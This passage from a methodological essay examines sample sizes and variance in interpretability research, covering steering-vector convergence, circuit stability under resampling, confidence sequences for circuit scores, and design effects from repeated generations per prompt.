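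The number of pairs needed depends on how well the differences agree. Let $c$ be the mean cosine similarity between the differences of two separate pairs. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.) Suppose that all differences have about the same length $L$, and that the peculiar parts are independent and nearly perpendicular to $\mu$ and to each other. Then:

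1. The dot product of two differences averages $cL^2$. Only the common part contributes to it, so $|\mu|^2 = cL^2$, and the peculiar part has a squared length of $(1-c)L^2$.
2. Averaging over $n$ pairs leaves $\mu$ as it is and divides the squared length of the peculiar part by $n$. So $|s|^2 = cL^2 + (1-c)L^2/n$.
3. The cosine between $s$ and $\mu$ is the length of $\mu$ divided by the length of $s$:

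$$\cos(s, \mu) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1-c}{cn}}}$$

| Pairs | $c = 0.05$ | $c = 0.1$ | $c = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 250 | 0.96 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

A researcher needs about 22 pairs to reach a cosine of 0.95 if $c$ is 0.3, but about 176 if $c$ is 0.05. The number needed varies by behaviour, but a small pilot gives a rough value of $c$.

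The assumption about perpendicular parts is plausible because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.012. But the peculiar parts are not random directions, and if activations vary mostly along a few directions, the noise can line up with $\mu$ by chance. Individual vectors will then scatter more widely around the formula's value. If the differences have very unequal lengths, a few long ones dominate the mean. This is probably a minor problem in Braun's data, where the lengths within each dataset had a roughly symmetric distribution with a single peak. The pairs also have to be independent, so fifty questions in five wordings each do not count as 250 pairs.

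Anyone who takes $c$ from a published plot should check which cosine it shows. Braun mostly plots the cosine between each pair's difference and the final steering vector. With many pairs, this cosine is about $\sqrt{c}$, so a $c$ of 0.05 appears as 0.22.

### A convergence test with built-in agreement

Braun also measured how quickly the vectors settle as pairs are added. For each of the 36 datasets, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then drew 25 random subsets at each size from 15 to 150 pairs in steps of 15, and compared each subset's vector with the reference. Most datasets passed a cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150, and Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most of them. The speed varied a good deal between datasets. In a second run with 10 to 100 pairs, the behaviours that were easiest to steer generally converged fastest, which the formula predicts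 if their differences agree more closely.

The test has a weakness, which is that the subsets come from the same 500 pairs as the reference. The agreement therefore has to reach 1 at 500 pairs, whatever the data look like. Under the assumptions above, the expected cosine between a subset of $m$ pairs and the full set of $N$ is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + k/N}{1 + k/m}}, \qquad k = \frac{1-c}{c}$$

If the differences have no common direction, a subset's cosine with the reference becomes $\sqrt{m/N}$. A subset of 150 out of 500 would then have a cosine of 0.55. The curve would still rise smoothly to 1 as the subset grows, so a rising curve is not evidence that a common direction exists.

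Braun's values are much higher than 0.55, so most of the datasets clearly had a common direction. The overlap inflates these values only slightly. A cosine of 0.95 at 150 pairs implies a $c$ of about 0.04, which would make the cosine with the true direction about 0.93. The overlap would matter more for a behaviour with a $c$ of 0.01, because the test would give 0.85 at 150 pairs when the cosine with the true direction was only 0.78.

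A fairer test splits the 500 pairs into two halves, which share no pairs, and compares the vector from each. If the pairs have no common direction, the expected cosine between the two vectors is zero. If the cosine is $h$, each vector has a cosine of about $\sqrt{h}$ with the true direction, and the vector from all 500 pairs has a cosine of about $\sqrt{2h/(1+h)}$. For $h = 0.93$, these are 0.96 and 0.98. The test needs no new data, because the researcher has already stored the differences.

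Even perfect agreement between the halves would apply only to one way of writing the pairs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper from the same project, compared seven prompt formats. These differed in whether the prompt had an answer attached, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or five worked examples. Repeated draws of 200 to 500 examples in one format gave almost the same vector, with cosines above 0.99. Some of this agreement may again come from overlap between draws, since each dataset has only 1,000 questions. But vectors for the same behaviours from different formats had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, a difference that collecting more pairs in one format would not have revealed.

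Fast convergence does not indicate a better steering vector. In Braun's thesis, prompt formats with an instruction and no attached answer converged fastest, and for most datasets ten pairs were enough for an average cosine similarity above 0.95. This is probably because the same instructions recur across pairs, so every difference contains the effect of the same wording. These vectors did not steer the model consistently better than the others.

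### Why studies disagree about the number of pairs

Researchers can also judge a sample by how well the resulting vector steers. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned reasoning models, setting many of their weights to zero so that they would take less compute to run. Pruned models often reach the right answer but then keep repeating themselves until they run out of tokens. To find a direction for stopping, the researchers replayed a correct solution up to a point where the answer was clear and let the pruned model continue from there many times. They subtracted the mean activation of the continuations that never stopped from the mean of those that did, and averaged this difference over many such points.

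In tests on two 7-billion-parameter models, steering vectors computed from 50 continuations of each kind worked about as well as those computed from 100 or the full set. In one test on programming problems, a pruned model finished 34.2% of its answers without steering and between 52.9% and 57.6% with it, depending on the sample size. The test had 95 problems with four answers each, which was enough to show that steering helped but probably too few to show a difference of a few percentage points between sample sizes.

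Bas and Novak (2025) concluded in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* that ten examples capture a behaviour's direction, but that 100 or more allow stronger steering before the text becomes incoherent. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, writing styles and imitations of famous people. For each behaviour, they made 200 examples by combining 20 questions with ten prompts, five that encouraged the behaviour and five that did not. When they varied the number of examples and the steering strength, vectors from small samples worked best at low strengths, while those from larger samples kept improving as the strength increased.

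| | Multiple-choice behaviours | Pruned reasoning models | Fifty behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example | a question with each of its two answers | a continuation that stops or fails to stop | an answer to a question under one prompt |
| Measure of success | cosine with the 500-pair vector | answers finished, accuracy | strength of the trait, quality of the text |
| Finding | about 150 pairs for most datasets, 250 used as default | 50 of each kind suffice | 10 capture the direction, 100 or more allow stronger steering |

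These results are easier to reconcile than they look, partly because "example" means something different in each study. Nguyen and colleagues compared continuations of the same text, so the content of the problem cancelled out, and they averaged each continuation over many tokens. Both steps probably raise $c$, so fewer examples are needed. But they took up to six continuations of each kind from a problem, so their 50 continuations were not independent and could have come from as few as nine problems. Similarly, the 200 examples for each behaviour in Bas and Novak's study came from only ten prompts and 20 questions.

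The steering strength $\lambda$ also matters, because adding $\lambda s$ scales the leftover noise along with the useful part $\mu$. If $c$ is 0.05, noise makes up about 66% of the vector's squared length with 10 pairs, 28% with 50 and 7% with 250. A noisy vector may work at low strength but ruin the text at high strength.

Vectors from small samples are also longer. With a $c$ of 0.05, a vector from 10 pairs is about 1.7 times as long as $\mu$, and one from 250 pairs is only 1.04 times as long. Bas and Novak saw the raw differences shrink as the sample grew. Unless researchers rescale their vectors, the same $\lambda$ changes the activations more when the sample is small, which could explain part of the result. The evidence is also narrow, because Bas and Novak's plot of sample size against strength covers only one of the 50 behaviours, a vegan persona.

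Fifty pairs may well be enough for a study that steers gently and compares closely matched texts. For strong steering or a behaviour with a low $c$, 250 pairs is safer.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

Even a vector very close to the true direction can have the wrong effect on many prompts. For each combination of behaviour and format, Braun and colleagues extracted a vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 prompts. They measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that matched the behaviour over the other answer, using the difference between their logits (the scores that the model turns into probabilities). Steering increased this preference in all seven formats when averaged over the behaviours, but decreased it on 29% to 43% of the prompts, depending on the format.

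The share also varied between behaviours, from 3% to 50%. A vector unrelated to the behaviour should give a share of roughly 50%, if the matching answer is the first option as often as the second. An average over all 36 behaviours therefore combines some that steering controls well with others that it hardly controls.

These reversals are not sampling noise. The researchers read the logits directly, with and without the vector, instead of sampling answers, so a decrease on a given prompt is a real effect of that vector. (A tiny decrease counts as much as a large one, however, so the share does not show how much harm steering does.)

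An experiment can have enough test prompts to show that steering works on average but too few to estimate how often it backfires. Suppose the effects on individual prompts follow a normal distribution and a third of them are negative. The average effect is then 0.43 standard deviations above zero, and a test with a little over 40 prompts has 80% power to detect it. With 40 prompts, however, the 95% interval around the share of negative effects is about plus or minus 15 percentage points. Narrowing it to plus or minus 5 points takes about 340 prompts.

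A better estimate of the direction would do little to reduce the reversals. If $c$ is 0.05, a vector from 250 pairs already has a cosine of 0.96 with the true direction. If a perfect estimate increased the average effect by 4% and left the spread between prompts unchanged, the share of reversals in the normal example would fall from 33.3% to 32.7%.

A better explanation, from Braun and colleagues, is that some behaviours do not correspond to one direction in the model. If the differences between paired activations point in many directions, their mean can be estimated very precisely and still be wrong for many individual prompts. A low $c$ therefore slows convergence and also makes the mean a poor summary of the individual cases. More pairs can fix only the slow convergence. Across the 36 datasets, closer agreement between the differences was associated with larger effects and fewer reversals.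 This correlation comes from a single model, Llama 2-7B-Chat, and Braun and colleagues are unsure whether it extends to methods that do more than add a fixed vector.

Bas and Novak's results seem to conflict with this. They found no relationship between how far apart the positive and negative examples were and how well steering worked, with a correlation of −0.045 across 50 behaviours. But they measured the size of the separation, and the average difference can be large even when the examples are widely scattered. Also, with 50 behaviours, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so a modest relationship remains possible.

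### One vector is one vector

If a researcher applies one vector to 500 prompts, the confidence interval shows how much the average effect might change with new prompts, but not how much it might change if she collected new pairs and extracted the vector again. The same problem appeared with probes, where resampling only the test examples leaves out the effect of retraining.

*Genesis Steering* (2026), for example, reports such intervals when comparing vectors extracted from different selections of 128 training examples. At the weakest of four steering strengths, one vector has a success rate of 0.950 ± 0.022. The binomial formula gives 0.022 for 100 prompts, so the interval seems to cover only the choice of prompts. At higher strengths, many rates are 1.000 ± 0.000, which understates the uncertainty because the formula is unreliable near 100%.

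The comparison gives some indirect evidence about extraction. At the weakest strength, four vectors extracted from different selections of examples had rates between 0.93 and 0.97, so the choice of examples made little difference. But the researchers chose these examples by ranking them, and the spread between random samples could be different.

Suppose, as an invented example, that steering raises the rate of some behaviour by 20 points, with a standard error of 2 points from 500 prompts. Suppose also that the true effects of vectors extracted from new samples of pairs have a standard deviation of 4 points. These are the resulting 95% intervals, if both spreads are known and independent:

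| Design | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| One vector, 500 prompts, extraction ignored | ± 4 points |
| One vector, 500 prompts, extraction included | ± 9 points |
| One vector, 5,000 prompts, extraction included | ± 8 points |
| Five vectors, the same 500 prompts, extraction included | ± 5 points |

Ten times as many prompts barely help, because the variation between vectors dominates. Four more vectors help much more.

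*Topological Steering* (2026) reports this kind of repetition. Its robustness test runs the full procedure five times with different random seeds and computes a 95% interval from the five results. All five runs separated harmful from harmless activations better than a baseline direction did. That agreement is weak evidence on its own, since five fair coins all land the same way about 6% of the time. The interval is stronger evidence because it also uses the size of the improvements, but with five runs it is reliable only if the improvements are roughly normally distributed. Changing the seed captures the variation from new data only if it changes which examples go into the vector.

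Braun and colleagues call repeating the extraction redundant with 200 to 500 examples, because the vectors hardly change, but they found that vectors from 5 to 30 examples varied too widely to compare formats. This fits the formula when $c$ is high. For a behaviour with a $c$ of 0.05, however, two vectors from separate sets of 250 pairs would have a cosine of only about 0.93. Bootstrapping the vector is a check that takes little compute. It means redrawing the stored differences with replacement, recomputing the vector and testing it again. A developer who plans to use one particular vector needs only an interval over prompts.

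### Random directions as controls

Adding any large vector to the activations may change what a model does, so researchers often compare a steering vector with a random vector of the same length. The effect of a random vector depends on which one they draw, so using only one gives the control a sample size of one, however many prompts they run.

A steering vector that is no better than a random direction will still beat a single random control half of the time. If a researcher draws 19 random directions, such a vector has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all of them, so a one-sided test at the 5% level needs at least 19. A test at the 1% level needs at least 99. In *Genesis Steering*, the random control had rates between 0.47 and 0.52 at the four strengths, while most of the steering vectors were at or near 1.00. With a gap that large, a few random directions would probably be convincing. With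 a gap of five points, the researcher needs to know how much random directions differ from each other.

How the controls are drawn also matters. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to show that the stopping directions from differently pruned versions of a model were similar. For one model, the cosines between them were at least 0.87, while two random directions in a space of that size would have an average absolute cosine of at most 0.02. They also shuffled the "stopped" and "did not stop" labels of the continuations 200 times and computed a direction from each shuffle. These directions had average cosines of 0.32 to 0.43 with the real ones, probably because activations vary much more along some directions than others, so even meaningless differences between them tend to line up. The real similarity was higher than this shuffled baseline in all 15 comparisons, but the gap was much smaller than the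 gap from random directions.

For a vector from paired activations, the equivalent control is to flip the sign of each difference at random before averaging. This keeps the natural variation of the activations but removes the link to the behaviour. The resulting vectors are shorter because the part that the differences share mostly cancels. With 250 pairs and a $c$ of 0.05, they are about a quarter as long as the steering vector, so the researcher has to rescale them before comparing their effects.

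## Circuits: how the choice of inputs changes the components found

More data bring a steering vector closer to a single direction. To find a circuit, researchers score thousands of candidate components and connections on a set of inputs and keep the highest-scoring ones, so a different sample of inputs can change which ones they keep.

### Patching one pair of inputs

The scores come from activation patching. The researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another run and measures how the output changes. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, illustrate it with a task called Greater-Than. The clean input is "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", which should end in a number above 73. The corrupted input has 1901 in place of 1973, which removes the constraint and leaves the rest of the sentence as it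 was. To score one connection inside the model, the researcher proceeds as follows:

1. She runs the model on the corrupted input and stores all its activations.
2. She runs it on the clean input and records how much more probability it gives to endings above 73 than to the others.
3. She repeats the clean run, but replaces the value that passes along this one connection with the stored value from the corrupted run.
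4. The score is the drop in the measure between steps 2 and 3.

If the measure falls from 0.80 to 0.65 (invented figures), the connection has a score of 0.15 for this pair. A score near zero means the model performs about as well without the information about the start year that the connection carries.

Researchers call these connections edges. Each one links the output of a component, such as an attention head, to the input of a later component. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that many circuit studies use, has 32,491 edges. Exact patching needs a separate run for each edge on each input, so 100 inputs require more than three million runs.

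Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids this by estimating all the scores together. It takes the clean value of an activation $a$ minus its corrupted value and multiplies this difference by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output measure $m$ changes with that activation:

$$s \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The estimate is accurate only if $m$ changes roughly linearly between the two values. A refinement called EAP-IG therefore averages the gradient over several steps between the clean and the corrupted input.

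A single pair of inputs may be unusual, so researchers average each edge's score over a dataset of pairs. They then rank the edges by the size of their average score and keep the highest-ranked ones.

### How much the circuits overlapped

Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much EAP-IG circuits depend on the inputs. They studied GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version on three tasks: Greater-Than, indirect object identification (IOI) and subject-verb agreement. In IOI, the text names two people, one of whom gives something away, and the model has to name the other. In subject-verb agreement, the model has to choose the verb form that fits a singular or plural noun.

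To select a circuit, they started with the 30 highest-ranked edges and added more, up to 2,000, until the selection contained a path from input to output. They varied the inputs in three ways:

- They drew 100 bootstrap datasets, each made by sampling from the original dataset with replacement.
- They generated new datasets of the same kind.
- They paraphrased the prompts.

They compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

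$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Two 20-edge circuits that share 15 edges have an index of 15/25, or 0.6, and identical circuits have an index of 1. The researchers also measured circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit alone and the full model make different predictions.

| | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
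| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 |

If two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.561 means they share about 72% of their edges, and 0.79 means about 88%. This is far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 edges from GPT-2 small would usually share none. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied analytic choices on one model and one task, also found circuits to be more stable than random ones of the same size, with an instability score of 0.27 compared with 0.42.

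Méloux and colleagues concluded that a circuit found using a single dataset may be an artefact of the sample. In a revised version of the paper, they examined the scores of individual inputs to look for the cause. With exact patching, the standard deviation of an edge's score across inputs was about half the mean. With the gradient approximation, it was often larger than the mean.

### Small errors, different circuits

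Averaging removes most of that variation. If an edge's scores have a standard deviation equal to their mean, the average over $n$ independent inputs has a relative standard error of $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 10% with 100 inputs. With exact patching, the error would be about 5%. Errors of this size would hardly matter to a researcher who only wanted to know how important one edge is.

They matter much more when a researcher has to rank edges and keep only the top ones. In the invented example below, a circuit consists of the four edges with the highest scores, and two researchers estimate the scores from different samples of inputs. Asterisks mark the edges each researcher keeps.

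| Edge | True average score | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.05* | 0.93* |
| B | 0.90 | 0.85* | 0.97* |
| C | 0.52 | 0.55* | 0.48 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.53* |
| E | 0.49 | 0.52* | 0.46 |
| F | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.50* |

No estimate is off by more than 8%, but the circuits share only two of six edges, a Jaccard index of 0.33. If the researchers had kept only the top two edges, the circuits would have been identical, because the gap between the scores of B and C is much larger than the errors. The overlap therefore depends on how many edges have scores close to the cutoff.

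Using more inputs makes the results more reliable, but slowly. If the scores of C and D vary independently and have standard deviations equal to their means, C and D end up in the wrong order about 39% of the time with 100 inputs and about 0.3% of the time with 10,000. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) measured the effect of sample size on circuits in vision transformers, which process images. For its main comparison, it computed 20 circuits for each class of images, each from a different sample of 128 images. It also varied the number of images, and the circuits became steadily more stable as that number grew.

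The search for a path can increase the differences between circuits found with different inputs. If one edge in a path drops below the threshold, the search has to add edges until it finds another path, which can include many unrelated to the missing one.

Data from GPT-2 small are consistent with a few clear edges and many borderline ones. Méloux and colleagues computed 330 circuits, varying several settings of the method along with the resampling. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and about half of these appeared in fewer than 10% of the circuits. Four edges exceed 80% in the published list of frequencies, though the caption of the accompanying figure gives seven. Because the settings changed too, these frequencies do not show how much of the variation came from the inputs.

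### Is the bootstrap really the least stable?

The averages for the three kinds of resampling do not cover the same experiments. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, where the Llama circuits had errors of 74% to 80%, so the average for paraphrases leaves out a hard task. The appendices give the Jaccard index for each model and task, which allows a comparison of like with like:

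| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama Instruct, Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Llama, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| **Average of these five** | **0.43** | **0.75** | **0.80** |
| Llama, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
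| Llama Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |

On the five shared combinations, the gap between the bootstrap and the other two methods is even wider than in the published averages. The difference in circuit error between new datasets and paraphrases, however, nearly disappears. The published figures are 0.300 and 0.150, but the averages over the shared combinations are 0.16 and 0.15. (For the bootstrap, the average is 0.38.)

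The perfect score in the last row is less impressive than it looks because the standard method found a circuit with only one edge for this model and task on the original dataset. If the resampled circuits also had one edge, they could only be identical or completely different. The bootstrap average over the other seven combinations is 0.50.

The repeated and omitted inputs in a bootstrap dataset cannot explain why the bootstrap figures are lower, even though such a dataset contains only about 63% of the distinct inputs in the original. If an edge's scores have variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between its average scores on two bootstrap datasets of size $n$ has a variance of about $2\sigma^2/n$, as it does for two new datasets of that size. The bootstrap circuits should, if anything, overlap slightly more, because they all share the peculiarities of one original dataset.

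The circuit errors suggest a different cause. These are the figures for IOI:

| Model | Original dataset | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The error was already high on the original dataset, before any resampling. For IOI and Greater-Than, Méloux and colleagues took the original dataset from an earlier paper and made the new datasets with a generator from another source. The two sources may differ in their sentences or in the number of inputs, and a smaller dataset would by itself give less stable circuits. For agreement, they describe only a generator, and the Llama models' gap between bootstrap and new datasets is only 0.08 to 0.14. Much of the apparent weakness of bootstrapped circuits therefore probably comes from the original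 datasets. Separating the effect of resampling from that of the original dataset would require bootstrapping a generated dataset and comparing the results with new datasets of the same size.

The small number of models also limits what these results can show. Méloux and colleagues note that GPT-2's circuits were more stable than Llama's and suggest that circuits may be harder to find in larger models. But they compared only one small model with two versions of one larger model. On new IOI datasets, the Jaccard index was 0.88 for GPT-2 small and 0.86 for Llama-3.2-1B, so the difference in stability also depends on the data.

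Averages can also hide wide variation in how similar pairs of circuits are. For Llama on IOI, the bootstrap average was 0.39 with a standard deviation of about 0.33, so some pairs were nearly identical and others had almost nothing in common. The 4,950 pairs formed from a hundred circuits are not independent observations, because each circuit appears in 99 pairs and all the circuits come from one dataset.

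### Templates and borderline edges

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) is a response to this work. Its researchers drew four subsamples of 1,000 without replacement from about 10,000 inputs for each task and computed a circuit from each subsample. Their scoring method, CEAP, produced more stable circuits than EAP-IG, and these circuits matched the full model's behaviour about as well. Part of the instability therefore comes from the scoring method rather than the model.

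They also found that different sentence templates activate different circuits, so they searched for a circuit separately for each template. A dataset that mixes templates gives an average of several mechanisms, and the resulting circuit may not match any of them. Suppose an edge scores 0.8 in one template and 0 in another. With equal numbers of inputs from each, its average score is 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 would remove the edge, even though the model depends on it for the first template.

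The number of templates also affects the sample size, as the number of wordings does in other experiments. A thousand prompts made by inserting different names into five templates contain only five wordings, so they are weak evidence about other wordings.

Researchers can repeat the analysis and report how often each edge appears, instead of reporting a single list. In the example with six edges, A and B would appear almost every time, while the other two places would vary among C, D, E and F. *CIRCUS* (2026) does this across different settings of the analysis and sorts the edges into core, contingent and noise. The frequencies depend on which settings the researcher includes, and its tests covered only short factual prompts on models with one to two billion parameters.

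*Certified Circuits* (2026) applies the same idea to the data. It deletes random parts of the dataset 1,000 times and keeps a component only if it appears often enough in the resulting circuits. It leaves borderline components undecided. The circuits were highly stable across 40 random seeds for each of 100 image classes. But changing the seed changes only the deletions, so this test does not show how much the circuits would differ with a new sample of images.

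Méloux and colleagues recommend that papers report the average Jaccard index under bootstrap resampling, and they tentatively suggest 0.8 as a threshold for stability. A fixed threshold is harder for small circuits to meet. Two seven-edge circuits that differ in one edge have an index of 0.75 and fail, while two 20-edge circuits that differ in two edges have an index of 0.82 and pass. The index is therefore hard to interpret without the circuits' size and the number of inputs.

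### Testing a circuit that someone has already found

Some questions are about one particular circuit, regardless of which circuit another sample would have produced. In 2024, Shi and colleagues developed hypothesis tests for such questions and applied them to six published circuits. Researchers had built two of the circuits into a model by hand and discovered the other four in trained models. The three strictest tests check whether a circuit performs as well as the full model, whether removing it also removes the model's ability to do the task, and whether all its edges are necessary. The hand-built circuits behaved as expected. Of the four discovered circuits, one passed two of these tests and another passed the test for unnecessary edges. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the discovered circuits made little difference.

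The test of equal performance assumes that the circuit and the model are equivalent and looks for evidence against it. A circuit passes if that evidence is too weak, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues allowed a tolerance of 10 points, so a circuit counts as equivalent if it outperforms the model on 40% to 60% of inputs. If the model is actually better on 70% of inputs, then by a simple binomial test at the 5% level, the circuit would still pass about 89% of the time with 20 inputs, but less than 1% of the time with 400.

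They also proposed easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. As with random steering vectors, the researcher must draw enough random circuits to know how much they vary.

### An interval for a circuit's score

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides intervals for such scores. The method starts by defining what the researcher is trying to measure. She states a distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$ and a distribution of interventions $\Pi$, and chooses a score $Y$ between 0 and 1. The target is the average score over both distributions:

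$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{D},\, I \sim \Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,]$$

For a circuit, $Y$ can be the recovery score. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted input, copies in the activations of the circuit's components from the clean run, and measures how much of the gap between corrupted and clean performance the copied activations close. A score of 0 means they close none of the gap, and 1 means they close all of it.

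The choice of interventions can greatly change how closely a reduced network appears to match the original. In one experiment, Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. He then compared the reduced network with the original while overwriting some of the remaining units with their values from another image. The two networks agreed in 99.0% of cases when each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being overwritten, but in 68.9% when the chance was 50%.

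Once the target is fixed, the simplest interval comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent scores between 0 and 1. To estimate $\theta$ to within $\pm\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

inputs. For an interval of plus or minus 0.05 at 95% confidence, this gives $\ln(40)/0.005$, or about 738 inputs. The usual normal approximation would need at most 385, but it is unreliable near 0 and 1.

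### Stopping early

The figure of 738 applies only if the researcher chooses the sample size in advance. In practice, she may check the results after every 100 inputs and stop when they seem clear. Each check adds another chance of a false positive, and with an ordinary test at the 5% level, ten equally spaced checks raise the false positive rate to about 19%.

Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks at the results and whenever she stops. A simple way to construct one is to divide the permitted error, $\delta = 5\%$, among all possible sample sizes. The interval after $n$ inputs receives a share of $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$, and these shares add up to $\delta$. The resulting intervals are wider, so the researcher now needs about 4,170 inputs to reach plus or minus 0.05, nearly six times as many.

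Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the scores are all 0 or 1. If they vary less, a method based on betting needs fewer inputs. For each candidate value $m$ of the average, a hypothetical gambler bets on whether the next score will be above or below $m$. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20. The method therefore rules out every $m$ at which the gambler reaches 20 times the stake, and the remaining values form the confidence interval. When the scores cluster tightly around their average, the gambler reaches that threshold after fewer bets at other values of $m$, so the interval narrows quickly.

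Asiaee tested this on the digit network and on IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, and reports that it reduced the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 30. These are some of the results:

| Claim | Simple sequence | Betting |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced digit network agrees in at least 90% of cases | 1,141 | 64 |
| Reduced digit network agrees in at least 95% of cases | 6,888 | 252 |
| IOI circuit of 13 heads recovers at least 0.90 | 1,875 | 102 |
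| IOI circuit of 13 heads recovers at least 0.95 | not within 2,000 | 357 |

Savings this large depend on scores that vary little. The digit network in the table almost always agreed with the original, and the IOI circuits had average recovery scores between 0.959 and 0.972. Borderline cases need many more inputs. When Asiaee kept only 128 units, agreement was about 92%, and one run needed 4,725 inputs to confirm that it exceeded 90%. The median for five other runs with the same settings was 1,217. An estimate of the inputs needed could therefore be several times too large or too small if it is based on a single run.

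The researcher can also sample more of the interventions that are likely to fail, and weight the results so that they still estimate the original average. Asiaee found this more useful for finding failures than for confirming success. For the digit network in the table, it roughly doubled the number of inputs needed to confirm 90% agreement, from 64 to 131.

All these intervals describe the score of a given circuit, not which edges another sample would select. They also assume that the researcher chose the circuit without using the test inputs. Méloux and colleagues followed the common practice of measuring a circuit's error on the inputs they used to find it, which tends to make the error lower than it would be on new inputs.

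To get intervals for every candidate edge, the researcher has to allow for the number of edges, most simply by dividing the permitted error probability by that number. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, Hoeffding's formula with a fixed sample size then gives about 2,816 inputs for intervals of plus or minus 0.05, less than four times the number for one edge. That would be enough to identify edges with large effects, but not to rank edges whose scores differ by only 0.01 or 0.02.

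## Repeated generations from the same prompt

A researcher who patches an activation and reads the model's probabilities gets the same score every time, but sampled answers to the same prompt vary. Sampling hundreds of answers takes less effort than writing new prompts, so researchers may be tempted to enlarge an experiment this way. Each repeat adds less information when the answers to a prompt closely resemble each other.

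### Two sources of variance

Suppose a researcher measures how often a steered model refuses requests. She uses $n$ prompts, samples $k$ generations from each, and scores each generation 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The score of generation $j$ on prompt $i$ is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + b_i + e_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the average refusal rate over all prompts of this kind, $b_i$ is the difference between prompt $i$'s own rate and that average, and $e_{ij}$ is the chance involved in sampling one generation. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance between prompts and $\sigma_w^2$ the average variance within a prompt. If the prompts are independent, and the generations from each prompt are independent draws, then:

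1. Averaging the $k$ generations from one prompt leaves $b_i$ as it is and divides the sampling variance by $k$. The prompt's average therefore has a variance of $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/k$.
2. Averaging over $n$ prompts divides this by $n$:

$$\text{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nk}$$

More prompts reduce both terms, but more generations per prompt reduce only the second.

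The intraclass correlation, $\rho = \sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2)$, is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. It is 0 if the model refuses every prompt at the same rate, and 1 if it always refuses some prompts and never refuses the others. With $\sigma^2$ for the total variance, the formula becomes

$$\text{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma^2}{nk}\,[1 + (k-1)\rho]$$

The fraction is the variance that $nk$ different prompts with one generation each would give. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which repetition increases that variance. Dividing the number of generations by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

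$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

As $k$ grows, this approaches $n/\rho$ but never exceeds it. At $\rho = 0.3$, a prompt is worth at most 3.3 independent observations, even with a million generations. The table shows four ways to spend a budget of 400 generations at this correlation:

| Layout | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval at a rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
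| 8 prompts × 50 generations | 15.7 | 25 | ± 19 points |
| 20 × 20 | 6.7 | 60 | ± 13 points |
| 80 × 5 | 2.2 | 182 | ± 7 points |
| 400 × 1 | 1 | 400 | ± 5 points |

A researcher who treated all generations as independent would report plus or minus 5 points in every row. (The top row resembles a common test for emergent misalignment, which asks eight questions many times and which a later section examines.)

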